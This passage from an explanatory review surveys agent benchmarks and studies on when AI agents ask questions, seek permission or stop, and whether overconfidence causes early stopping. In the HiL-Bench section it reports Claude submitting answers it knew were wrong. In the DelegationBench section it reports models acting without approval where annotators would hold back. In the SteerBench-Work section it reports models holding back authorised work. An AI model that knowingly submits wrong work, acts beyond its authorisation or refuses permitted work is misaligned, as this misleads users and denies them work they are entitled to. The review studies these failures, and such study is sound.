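Even the best database result fell from 90.7% to 39.3% when the agent had to ask for the missing facts. Much of this drop occurs because the agent must resolve every gap, so it can ask about most of what it needs and still fail most tasks. A database task has four gaps on average. If Claude had an independent 61% chance of finding each one, it would find all four in 14% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts 36% of the time.

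Agents with higher Ask-F1 scores don't always solve more tasks. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 has a higher Ask-F1 than Claude but solved 1.3% of tasks, compared with Claude's 9.4%. Claude asked more questions and found more gaps. A larger share of its questions found none, but only finding gaps affects whether the code works.

Ask-F1 also implies a threshold for when to ask another question. If every question on target finds a different gap, Ask-F1 equals 2h / (n + g), where h is the number of gaps found, n the number of questions and g the number of gaps. Another question then raises the expected score if its chance of finding a gap is more than half the current score. For example, an agent that has found two of four gaps with four questions has an Ask-F1 of 0.50. A fifth question raises the score to 0.67 if it finds a gap and lowers it to 0.44 if it doesn't, so asking it raises the expected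 score if the chance of finding a gap is above 25%. This threshold depends on how well the agent has done so far, but the right one for a user depends on the burden of answering and the harm from a mistake.

#### How the model families failed

Trinh and colleagues had another model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. In these runs, the GPT models mostly formed a wrong belief and acted on it. In one database task, the documentation stated that a column called "economic_resilience" did not exist, but GPT-5.4 built its query on it anyway. Wrong beliefs accounted for 76% to 89% of these models' reasoning failures on database tasks, and giving them the chance to ask someone changed little.

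Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed a problem and failed to resolve it. Trinh and colleagues emphasize that in 45% of the failures where Claude pursued the wrong goal or invented something (9 of 20 runs), it had recognized that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway. Claude had nobody to ask in those runs. When it could ask, the count was 8 of 20. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that noticing a gap and asking about it are separate skills.

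Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on database tasks, but nearly two-thirds of them were off target. Being able to ask also made it stall less. The share of its tool-use failures in which it never took the critical step fell from 28 of 50 to 3 of 17, but most of the steps it took instead were wrong.

On coding tasks, every model in this comparison missed more than 60% of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues suggest that agents know so many common engineering patterns that they fill a gap with a familiar default instead of noticing it. They also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, so training can reduce the weakness.

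Newer models solve far more of the tasks. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' public ranking for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7, about twice Claude Opus 4.6's 38.3. Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 third with 76.0, while GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.0. These scores are probably percentages of tasks solved, because most of them match a whole number of tasks out of 300. They are not directly comparable with the paper's original results, in which Opus 4.6 scored 24 across both task types.

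By the rough calculation above, an agent would need a recall of nearly 80% to solve 77% of the tasks, so the newest agents probably ask about most of the gaps. But the share of tasks solved doesn't penalize needless questions, so it can't show whether these agents also ask too much.

### Approval for ordinary actions

HiL-Bench tests whether agents ask for missing facts, but not whether they ask for approval. In DelegationBench, Pochampally shows a model an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model then chooses whether to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Of the 156 scenarios, 96 form matched pairs designed to differ in a single feature:

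- scope, or whether the user requested the action
- stakes, or how costly a mistake would be
- reversibility, or whether anyone can undo the action
- visibility, or whether other people will see the result

Three annotators labelled every scenario, and in 149 of them at least two agreed on the right response. The first two columns of numbers below compare each model's responses with the majority label. The last two show how often the model asked for permission on 48 of the scenarios, first when judging the proposed action and then when doing the task with simulated tools.

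| Model | Acted where annotators would not | Held back where annotators would act | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3% | 23.5% | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 38.5% | 26.7% | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% | 23.3% | 16.3% |
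| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 22.3% | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.8% | 22.0% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.3% | 23.5% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% | 10.0% | 0.4% |

All ten models sometimes acted when the annotators would have held back, and sometimes did the reverse. They differed mainly in how often they made the first error, which ranged from a fifth of the time to well over half.

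Some of these "errors" reflect disagreement between people. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.54 for whether to act and 0.44 for the choice among all four responses. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether to act in 74% to 80% of scenarios. The two Gemini models agreed with the majority about 76% of the time, so on this measure they are hard to tell apart from another annotator.

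High agreement with annotators doesn't show that a model responds to the right features, either. After seeing the benchmark, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looks for certain phrases, such as words that suggest risk. It matched the annotators in 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs, while the models shifted in the intended direction in 22 to 34.

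In the pairs that varied the stakes, the models acted 0 to 65 percentage points less often when a mistake would be more serious. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which agreed with the annotators most often overall, showed no change. This may not be a fault, because most annotators would have acted in only 10% of the low-stakes versions, so higher stakes could rarely change the right answer. Making an action irreversible reduced how often the models acted by 17 to 63 points, but making it visible to others had almost no effect. About half of the stakes and reversibility pairs also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed, so these effects are approximate.

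#### Asking less when acting

Every model asked for permission less often when it did the task than when it judged a proposed action. The rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and by 3 to 13 percentage points for the Claude and GPT-5.6 models.

When the models did the task themselves, they did not see the proposed action, they had to write their own tool calls, and the prompt no longer mentioned permission, although it did let them ask the user questions. Some of the drop may therefore not be a failure to ask when they should have. For example, if the user asks only for a review of calendar conflicts, a model that sees a proposed edit has a reason to ask about it, while a model working alone can list the conflicts without editing anything. In the 29 scenarios where Pochampally compared the tool calls in detail, models called the proposed tool in only 60% to 84% of episodes.

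The models could follow a written rule about when to ask. Pochampally gave three of them policies that determined the right decision, and their average accuracy across cases where they should act and cases where they should ask was between 97% and 100%. In 12 scenarios that plainly left out a necessary fact, all ten models chose to ask for it in all five trials. The contrast with HiL-Bench suggests that agents have much less trouble asking about an obvious gap than finding one during a long task.

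### Questions that could change the plan

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks designed to separate questions that could change a decision from those that could not. The tasks include routing vehicles and scheduling nurses. The agent receives a request and incomplete records, and a simulated operator has the missing facts, such as that a vehicle must be back at the depot by 10:00. The operator answers only questions about specific objects and sends at most 15 messages. The agent knows that its first plan will count.

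Because each task is an optimization problem, a solver can compute how much each hidden fact is worth. A plan's loss is 1 if nobody could carry it out, and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to a maximum of 1. The regret of a fact is:

regret = min over plans of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it does not)

Regret here is the loss that even the safest plan risks when the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds. If one plan is best either way, regret is zero and the agent doesn't need to ask. Unlike the value of information, regret doesn't depend on how likely the fact is, so the solver can compute it without knowing what the agent believes.

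A fact can greatly affect the outcome without being worth asking about. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit but leaves the best blend unchanged, so not knowing it causes zero regret once the agent knows the other facts. The price of maltose does change the best blend, and not knowing it causes a regret of 0.093.

The value of a question also depends on what the agent already knows. In a task about door-to-door rides, not knowing that one vehicle returns early leads to a regret of 0.353 if the agent has only the records, but 0.007 if it knows everything else. Not knowing about a 25-minute limit on rides leads to no regret on its own, but 0.141 once the agent knows the other facts. An agent that values questions one at a time would therefore not ask about the ride limit at the start.

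In most tasks, some of the facts that matter have "twins", which are facts of the same form about another object that don't change the best plan. An agent that asks indiscriminately should learn the same share of the twins as of the facts they are paired with.

| Model | Questions per task | Facts that matter, learned before the first plan | Twins learned before the first plan | First plans that nobody could carry out |
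|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% |

When the models had all the facts from the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were impossible to carry out, so missing information caused most of the failures. The three models that asked regularly learned more of the facts that matter than of the twins, but only by 5 to 11 percentage points, and each model's 95% intervals for the two shares overlap.

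This preference disappeared on 17 larger tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task, more than on the smaller tasks, but learned 37% of the facts that matter and 39% of the twins. An agent may not be able to choose its questions perfectly, because it can't know in advance which records are out of date. But it can use its solver to check which changes would upset its plan, and ask about those first. Tang and colleagues proposed such an agent as a baseline but did not test one, so we still don't know how much better an agent could choose its questions.

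#### Recovering after a bad plan

If the operator rejects the first plan, the agent can revise it twice. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after rejections. The other three models' average losses started between 0.60 and 0.82 and ended between 0.42 and 0.45. Scoring only the final plan would have hidden most of the difference in how the models asked.

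Recovery also depends on how helpful the person is. Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people played the operator. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's replies. The simulated operator used for the results above imitates this human behavior. In HiL-Bench, the simulated colleague gives the exact answer whenever the agent asks the right question, so an agent that scores well there may have more trouble with real people.

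### What each benchmark counts as a good question

| Benchmark | Good question | Needless question | Penalty for a needless question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench | Targets a planted gap | Targets anything else | Lower precision |
| DelegationBench | Comes where most annotators would not act | Comes where most annotators would act | Counts as an error |
| Ask2Decide | Concerns a fact that can change the best plan | Concerns a fact that cannot | None, apart from the limit on messages |

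Benchmarks can score the same question differently. Suppose an agent asks the user for permission before permanently deleting a file. DelegationBench may count this as the right response. HiL-Bench would count it as irrelevant unless the permission were one of the planted gaps, and Ask2Decide would give it no value if the answer could not change the plan.

HiL-Bench also includes only tasks with gaps, so it cannot show whether an agent asks needless questions when a request is already clear. DelegationBench and Ask2Decide both include cases where no question is needed, but their standards for judging questions have different weaknesses. DelegationBench relies on three people's opinions, while Ask2Decide's solver can assign a value only to questions that bear on a well-defined plan.

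None of the three studies compares an agent's stated probability of success with its decision to ask, so they offer only indirect evidence about whether agents fail to ask because they are overconfident or because they are reluctant to interrupt. In HiL-Bench, the prompt tells agents that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask about anything they cannot resolve. This makes reluctance a less likely reason that the GPT models didn't ask, and the wrong beliefs in their failed runs suggest overconfidence. Overconfidence explains Claude's runs less well, because Claude sometimes recognized that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway.

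DelegationBench provides more evidence about willingness. Being certain of the user's wishes doesn't replace approval there, so an agent can fail to ask without having any false belief. The drop between judging and acting also shows that a model can endorse asking in one setting and rarely ask in another, though it may not have considered whether to ask while working on the task.

In Ask2Decide, agents can ask questions without penalty until they run out of messages. An agent that knew its first plan had a 79% chance of being impossible should have kept asking, yet Gemini 3.8 Flash asked only 3.9 questions on average. It may have trusted its plan too much, or it may not have known what else to ask. GPT-6.1 Sol's results on the larger tasks suggest the second explanation, because it was willing to ask many questions but chose them no better than chance. Making an agent like that doubt itself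 more or interrupt more readily would help little.

### Needless questions and withheld work

The burden that questions place on a user depends on how readable and worthwhile they are, as well as how many there are. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) counts each question as one unit of burden, then adds up to one unit if it is hard to read and up to one more if it isn't worth asking, with a language model rating both. Asking a customer to confirm the only order on their account therefore counts as more of a burden than proposing a replacement that only the customer can approve. People also compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, and when they had a preference, their judgment of which took more effort matched this measure 75% of the time.

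Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks, where the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. Limiting them to between one and three questions reduced the burden on the user by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task reward. This shows that agents often ask questions that gain them little, but it doesn't show that all of the lost questions were needless, since the average reward across the three limits fell from 49.4 to 44.7 out of 100. The reward they kept also includes tasks they could have done without asking anything, so the limits may have removed a larger share of the questions' value than of the total reward.

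A model's rate of asking did not predict how much it gained. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much reward per unit of burden as any other model.

An agent can also hold back work that someone has already authorized. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tested 30 combinations of models and settings on 106 workplace scenarios based on public incidents. Each scenario stops just before an action, and the model must decide whether to allow it or hold it for review. Models held 28.1% of the actions they should have allowed and allowed 1.0% of those they should have held.

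Thirteen scenarios each look like a famous incident but reverse the evidence. In one of the original incidents, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 benefit recipients using a method that a legal review has found unlawful. All 30 configurations held the notices. In the reversed version, the agent is about to send one notice, and signed checks confirm the legal basis, the recipient's eligibility and due process. 24 of the 30 configurations still held the notice. Across all the incidents with a reversed version, models were right 98.5% of the time on the originals and 63.8% on the reversals.

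Models held back far too often and rarely let anything unsafe through, though the size of the imbalance depends on the labels and scenarios used. Serdar and Mertayak's main figures use the benchmark owner's judgements. Using the majority view of three other raters raises the rate of wrongly held work to 41.1% and lowers the rate of wrongly allowed work to 0.36%. Leaving out 17 scenarios in which the test software added a risk flag gives rates of 19.4% for wrongly held work and 1.25% for wrongly allowed work.

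DelegationBench seems to show the opposite, since its models often acted when annotators would not have. Models in both benchmarks judged an action that someone else had proposed, so the format doesn't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that SteerBench-Work's scenarios resemble well-known disasters, while DelegationBench's mostly involve everyday files, meetings and purchases. Models may react to how dangerous an action looks, and so ask too much about alarming actions and too little about ordinary ones. *AgentBoundary* (2026) points to a similar difficulty across 2,787 sets of related tasks. No system it tested consistently completed authorized work while also blocking harm that wasn't obvious from the request.

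A model may hold back authorized work because it gives great weight to avoiding mistakes, so holding back doesn't prove that it is underconfident. SteerBench-Work has models report their confidence but scores only whether they proceed or hold. Its rates may also overstate how often working agents hold back, because the models in DelegationBench asked much less often when they did the task themselves.

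### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in real sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while people interrupted it in 7.1%.

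Claude asks more often on complex tasks. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. A simpler explanation could be that complex tasks involve more decisions, so even an agent with a fixed chance of asking at each one would ask more often per turn.

Claude also classified the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 turns. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 21% of stops were to gather test results or other diagnostic information, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to obtain passwords or access, and 11% to get approval. The 11% figure understates how often users had to give permission, because Claude Code's default settings require a person to approve each action whether or not the agent asks.

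Many users turn off manual approval as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without it in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent. Some of these interruptions probably happened when Claude Code should have asked, but counting them would require judging what information was available to it at the time.

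## Whether false confidence is really the cause

Agents overestimate their chances of success, and they often stop before they have checked enough. One obvious explanation connects the two:

1. Agents are overconfident.
2. Their confidence governs when they stop.
3. Therefore, overconfidence makes them stop too soon.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. In the coding experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, reviewers were overconfident whichever model had written the patch, so the problem isn't just that agents favour their own work. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than other models' patches, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. The models also shared many of their mistakes. In 87% of cases, all three made the same prediction before the work began about whether the task would succeed, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

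A benchmark that only records when agents stop cannot establish the second premise, which is a causal claim. An agent may be overconfident but stop early for an unrelated reason. Even if both premises are true, overconfidence changes a decision only when it moves the agent's estimate across the threshold for acting, as the database example showed.

### Other explanations and what they predict

An agent that acts too early may not be overconfident. Training may have rewarded it for finishing, or it may give little weight to mistakes because someone else bears the consequences. It may notice doubt without acting on it, as when Claude submitted answers in HiL-Bench that it had recognized as wrong. It may also be unable to tell the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong, or it may have had no way to use more information.

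These explanations imply different outcomes if the agent learns the correct probability of success in each case, or if the penalty for mistakes stated in the prompt is higher.

| Explanation | Given the correct probability | Told that mistakes cost more |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Checks more where it had been too sure | Checks more, but still too little |
| Training rewarded finishing | Little change | Little change |
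| Mistakes cost the agent nothing | Little change | Checks more, if it adopts the stated cost |
| It notices doubt but doesn't act | Little change | Little change |
| It can't tell good cases from bad | Checks the right cases | Checks more on good and bad cases alike |
| More information wouldn't help | May hand over the task, but does no better alone | Works longer with no better results |

Asking the agent how confident it is can help separate explanations with similar predictions. If it reports serious doubt but stops gathering information anyway, it has detected the problem. Finding out whether training taught it to ignore that doubt would require changing the training reward.

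The last explanation is that further information may have little value. Lin and colleagues distinguish between the chance that a run will fail and the chance that intervening now would change the outcome. An agent with a 10% chance of success and no useful check left is right to stop checking, even if it wrongly believes its chance is 90%.

### Choosing which tasks to attempt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models' choices fit their own estimates of success. They offered each model 512 series of nine contracts to write Python code. A correct submission earned $1 and a wrong one lost $1. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on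 average.

All the models overestimated their success rate. For each level of profit a model had reached, Barkan and colleagues looked for the confidence threshold that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These thresholds reproduced nearly all the decisions. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates, and that inflated estimates led to poor choices.

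The fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models wrote the estimate and the decision in the same line. After writing "90%", a model may accept a contract to match that estimate, or it may write "90%" because it is about to accept. Either would produce a good fit. Accepting nearly every contract would too, because a threshold below the model's lowest estimate would then match almost every choice.

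Barkan and colleagues also used the thresholds to work out how much each model valued money. They report that every model preferred more money to less, as a rational agent should, but their formula guarantees this result. At a threshold of p, it makes the next dollar worth (1 − p)/p times as much as the last one, which is positive for any p between 0 and 1. At a threshold of 0.75, for example, the next dollar is worth a third as much.

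The calculation does show that the models were cautious. Someone indifferent to risk would accept these contracts at 50% confidence, and the models generally required more. The prompt may have caused this, since it told them to decline contracts they weren't confident about and warned that past failures were a sign of overconfidence.

An agent that overestimates its chances of success can compensate by requiring a higher estimate before it acts. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted about half of the offers, which was the right share, although it still greatly overestimated its success rate. Its profits rose even though it got no better at telling which tasks it could solve. A stricter threshold for accepting offers could explain the rise, but so could a small fall in its estimates, if many of them had been just above the threshold. GPT-4.1 remained about as confident as before,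 and its profit stayed near zero.

The experiment supports a link between stated confidence and choice, but the choice was whether to accept a contract, which starts a task rather than ending a search. In a separate experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call in longer coding tasks. They compared these estimates with whether the models eventually succeeded, but not with when the models chose to submit.

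### Measuring confidence before the choice

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) avoided the single-line problem by measuring confidence before the model had the option to abstain. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and the researchers took the probability of each option it chose as the basis for its confidence. They then asked the same questions again and let it abstain, which it did 56.6% of the time. For every ten points of additional confidence in the first round, its chance of abstaining fell by about 12 points. Confidence predicted abstention much better than the difficulty or wording of the question did, but a statistical model using confidence alone still fitted the choices only modestly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 is a perfect fit.

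The researchers also asked each model, in a separate pass, to rate its confidence in its earlier answer. In all four models they analysed, this stated confidence helped predict abstention even after they accounted for the probability-based measure, although it was worse than that measure at separating right answers from wrong ones. An inaccurate self-report can therefore still reflect something that influences the choice to abstain. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained only 4% of the time.

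To test whether confidence affects abstention, researchers changed the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations separately over 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages while the model responded to other questions. The model abstained on 7.0% of questions when they pushed it hardest towards high confidence and on 66.5% when they pushed it hardest towards low confidence.

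This is the most direct evidence for the second premise, but the researchers may have changed more than confidence. They defined high and low confidence by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the difference they added could include a general tendency to abstain. They attribute 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence, but they measure those shifts by the same gap. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the gap was negative, which makes this measure of confidence nearly equivalent to the choice it is supposed to explain.

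#### Adding a sentence of doubt

In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) let a model reason about a question, then inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" into its reasoning. Everything before the inserted sentence was identical in both cases. The model could then continue reasoning before it answered or called a tool.

Across nine openly available models and two sets of questions, the sentence of doubt raised the rate of tool calls by a median of 20.6 percentage points compared with the sentence of confidence. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points. Expressions of confidence can therefore change whether a model calls a tool, although the experiment does not show that the sentence changed the model's own confidence.

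A median of 42% of the changed decisions were appropriate, only two percentage points better than changing decisions at random. A change was appropriate if the model called the tool on a problem it got wrong alone, or answered directly on one it got right alone. But the same sentence appeared on every problem, so it gave no information about which ones needed the tool. A model that always followed it would do no better than chance on this measure, however well it could judge its own answers. The low score of the most responsive models is therefore weak evidence that they can't tell when they need the tool.

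In 17 of 18 comparisons made before anyone inserted a sentence, the models called tools more often on problems they would fail than on problems they would solve, by a median of 5.6 points. They had some ability to tell these problems apart, but it had only a small effect on whether they called a tool.

In another condition, the prompt offered a free expert that was always correct. Models still answered alone on 19% to 96% of problems. When help is free and perfect, any doubt is enough reason to ask for it, as in the off-switch game. Overconfidence could explain these answers only if the models were completely certain, so habit or distrust of the expert is a more natural explanation.

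### Raising the price of a mistake

If agents use their confidence sensibly, they should become more careful as mistakes become more serious. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points. A model should answer only if its probability of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 91% for a penalty of 10.

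Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 100 barely changed the models' stated confidence or how often they abstained. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer had almost no effect either. The researchers then applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence and calculated how it would have scored. The table shows results for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and scaled by the size of the penalty.

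| Model | Score from its own choices | Score from applying the rule to its stated confidence | Share of the loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −0.69 | 0.00 | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | −0.61 | −0.03 | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.78 | −0.46 | 40% |

A model that never answered would score zero, so the last column shows how much of the loss came from failing to act on stated doubt. The rest came from stated confidence that was too high. Overconfidence was harmful, but in nine of the ten models the failure to act on doubt accounted for more than half of the loss. This division applies only to high penalties. At penalties of 5 or less, the models' choices mostly agreed with their stated confidence, so correcting the choices would have helped less.

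Several explanations could account for why the penalty didn't change the models' behavior. Training may have led them to answer regardless, they may have ignored the penalty because it was only text in a prompt, or they may have failed to work out what it implied.

Kumaran and colleagues removed that last step by telling models the threshold, as in "if you are more than 70% confident", and GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. It was too cautious, since with a stated threshold of about 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 80%. Gemma hardly responded to the same prompt, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold. A model's failure to respond to one prompt therefore doesn't show that it can't adjust.

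#### The same probability, different choices

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) came closer to separating how confident a model is from how confident it must be to act. Eight models made predictions such as whether a lender would approve a loan. The prompt included a simple statistical rule and its accuracy, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person.

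Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but the accuracy at which it escalated half the time ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for two models, whose fitted escalation rates stayed above half even at perfect accuracy. A threshold of 53% makes sense if a mistake is about twice as bad as an escalation, and a threshold of 91% makes sense if a mistake is about eleven times as bad. The models were not told how bad either outcome was, so neither threshold was necessarily wrong. But differences in calibration alone do not easily explain why the models behaved so differently when given the same figures.

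When the prompt said that a mistake was four times as bad as escalating, the model should have acted only if its chance of being right was above 75%. Adding this statement to the prompt raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct decisions only from 62% to 64%, but to 79% when the model could also reason at length. For GPT-5-mini, the statement and extra reasoning together raised the share from 65% to 87%. At least some models can therefore take into account how bad each outcome is when they also have a probability and time to reason, so their earlier choices did not come from a fixed habit of acting.

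DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's "revealed confidence" from how often it then escalated. By this measure, models were overconfident in 66% of comparisons, but their confidence did not predict their escalation thresholds. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, was very overconfident and still escalated most of the time. The measure is valid only if removing the figure left each model's threshold unchanged. The figure was also the accuracy of the statistical rule, so it would overstate a model's chance of being right if the model's prediction differed from the rule's.

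### Evidence from people

Psychologists face the same problem, because people are usually less confident when they are less accurate. Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018), in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making*, separated confidence from accuracy by changing the kind of evidence people saw. In one condition the evidence was weak, and in the other it was stronger but more variable. People were equally accurate in both but less confident with the variable evidence. When 20 participants could choose to see more evidence before answering, they did so more often in the variable condition. The paper's preregistered replication, with 50 participants, had the same result.

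Since accuracy was the same, it cannot explain the difference. But variable evidence could also make another look seem more useful, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of confidence from that of the expected value of information.

*A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* (Desender, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) used a similar task, in which people judged whether eight coloured shapes were redder or bluer on average. Participants gained 5 points for a correct answer, lost 5 for a wrong one, and gave up 1 for a second, easier look. The second look was therefore worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by more than ten percentage points. The conditions differed slightly in performance and not significantly in confidence, so the researchers could not repeat the matched comparison. Instead, they trained a classifier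 to recognize high and low confidence from brain recordings on trials where participants had to answer at once. For each participant, the classifier then predicted which other trials would lead that person to ask for another look. The researchers used only trials where the first answer was correct, so the classifier could not succeed just by detecting mistakes.

Doctors' decisions are closer to an agent's work, but the evidence is less controlled. *Physicians' diagnostic accuracy, confidence, and resource requests* (Meyer, Payne, Meeks and colleagues, 2013) tested 118 physicians on four written cases. They correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, yet their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident physicians requested fewer additional tests. *Bold and Wrong*, which includes comments from co-author Hardeep Singh, reports that the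 physicians generally did not seek more tests or consultations for the harder cases, although the study found that they did request more reference materials.

The study didn't experimentally vary the physicians' confidence, so it can't show that confidence caused them to request fewer tests. A physician who thought they recognized a familiar pattern might have both felt sure and seen no test worth ordering.

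Even in people, the effect of distorted confidence on information seeking is less certain than the effect of ordinary confidence. *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* notes that there is little direct evidence on whether systematic overconfidence makes people seek less information.

The colour experiments show that confidence can influence people's searches separately from accuracy, which makes the same mechanism plausible in language models but does not show that they have it. Participants made hundreds of quick judgements for points they were paid for, while an agent may work for hours under habits learned in training. The physicians resemble agents in that their confidence barely changed when their accuracy collapsed, but this supports the first premise more than the second. The human studies are most useful as designs to copy.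 Researchers could find two sets of tasks on which an agent succeeds equally often but reports different confidence, then compare how long it searches before it acts.

### What an experiment needs

Before blaming miscalibration for a stopping error, researchers have to show that stopping was an error. They could reuse the method suggested earlier for needless searches, pausing the agent just before it commits and measuring how often copies of it succeed if they commit at once. With 32 copies and a true success rate of 80%, the standard error is about seven percentage points, small enough to distinguish 80% from 99%. Other copies would run another check before committing. If the check did not raise the success rate enough to be worth running, the agent was right to stop.

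Researchers should ask a separate set of copies of the agent for their confidence, so that the question can't influence the choice being studied. They should then tell some of the remaining copies the measured chance of success, while keeping the evidence, tools and stated costs the same. The others should receive a neutral message, because any added text may change the choice. In Saxena and Upadhyay's experiment, the neutral sentence "This is the answer I arrived at" lowered one model's rate of tool calls by 31 points. Cases where the agent's estimate was already right are a second control. If the correct figure makes the agent check more in those cases too, it is acting as a general prompt for caution.

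The researchers would repeat all of this with a higher stated penalty for mistakes. An agent that knows its chance of success but changes its behavior only when the penalty rises was probably giving mistakes too little weight. If neither change has any effect, they could retrain the agent with a different reward to see whether training had taught it to stop.

The reduction in excess loss would then show how much of the error came from false beliefs. In the database example, an agent that is 99% sure of a plan with an 80% chance of being right skips the test and incurs an excess loss of 12.1. Suppose 70% of copies run the test after learning the true figure, and none do after the neutral message. Learning the true figure then reduces the average excess loss from 12.1 to 3.6, so false belief accounts for 8.5 of the 12.1.

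Across many tasks, researchers could also split the loss due to false belief into two parts. They would give another group of copies the agent's own estimates, recalibrated against past results. Whatever loss this removes came from miscalibration. If giving copies the measured chance for each case removes more loss, the difference came from the agent's inability to tell good cases from bad.

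## Correcting the decision without retraining the model

An operator who can't retrain the model behind an agent can still change how the agent's confidence leads to a decision. Most methods estimate the agent's chance of success, correct the estimate using the results of past tasks, and put it into a rule that accounts for the resources that checking uses and the harm a mistake would do. The correction addresses miscalibration. Having a program apply the rule also helps when a model acts despite reporting low confidence or doesn't adjust for a penalty stated in the prompt.

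### Recalibration

Recalibration replaces an agent's stated confidence with its success rate on past tasks where it stated that confidence. Isotonic regression, a standard method, also assumes that the chance of success never falls as stated confidence rises. Where past results break this pattern, it merges neighbouring confidence levels and gives them their combined success rate.

Suppose an agent has written 100 plans like the one in the database example, with the same losses for acting on a wrong plan, redoing a plan and testing a plan.

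| Stated confidence | Past plans | Plans that were right | Recalibrated confidence | Choice before | Choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 4 | 20% | Test | Redo |
| 80% | 20 | 12 | 50% | Test | Test |
| 90% | 20 | 8 | 50% | Test | Test |
| 99% | 40 | 32 | 80% | Act | Test |

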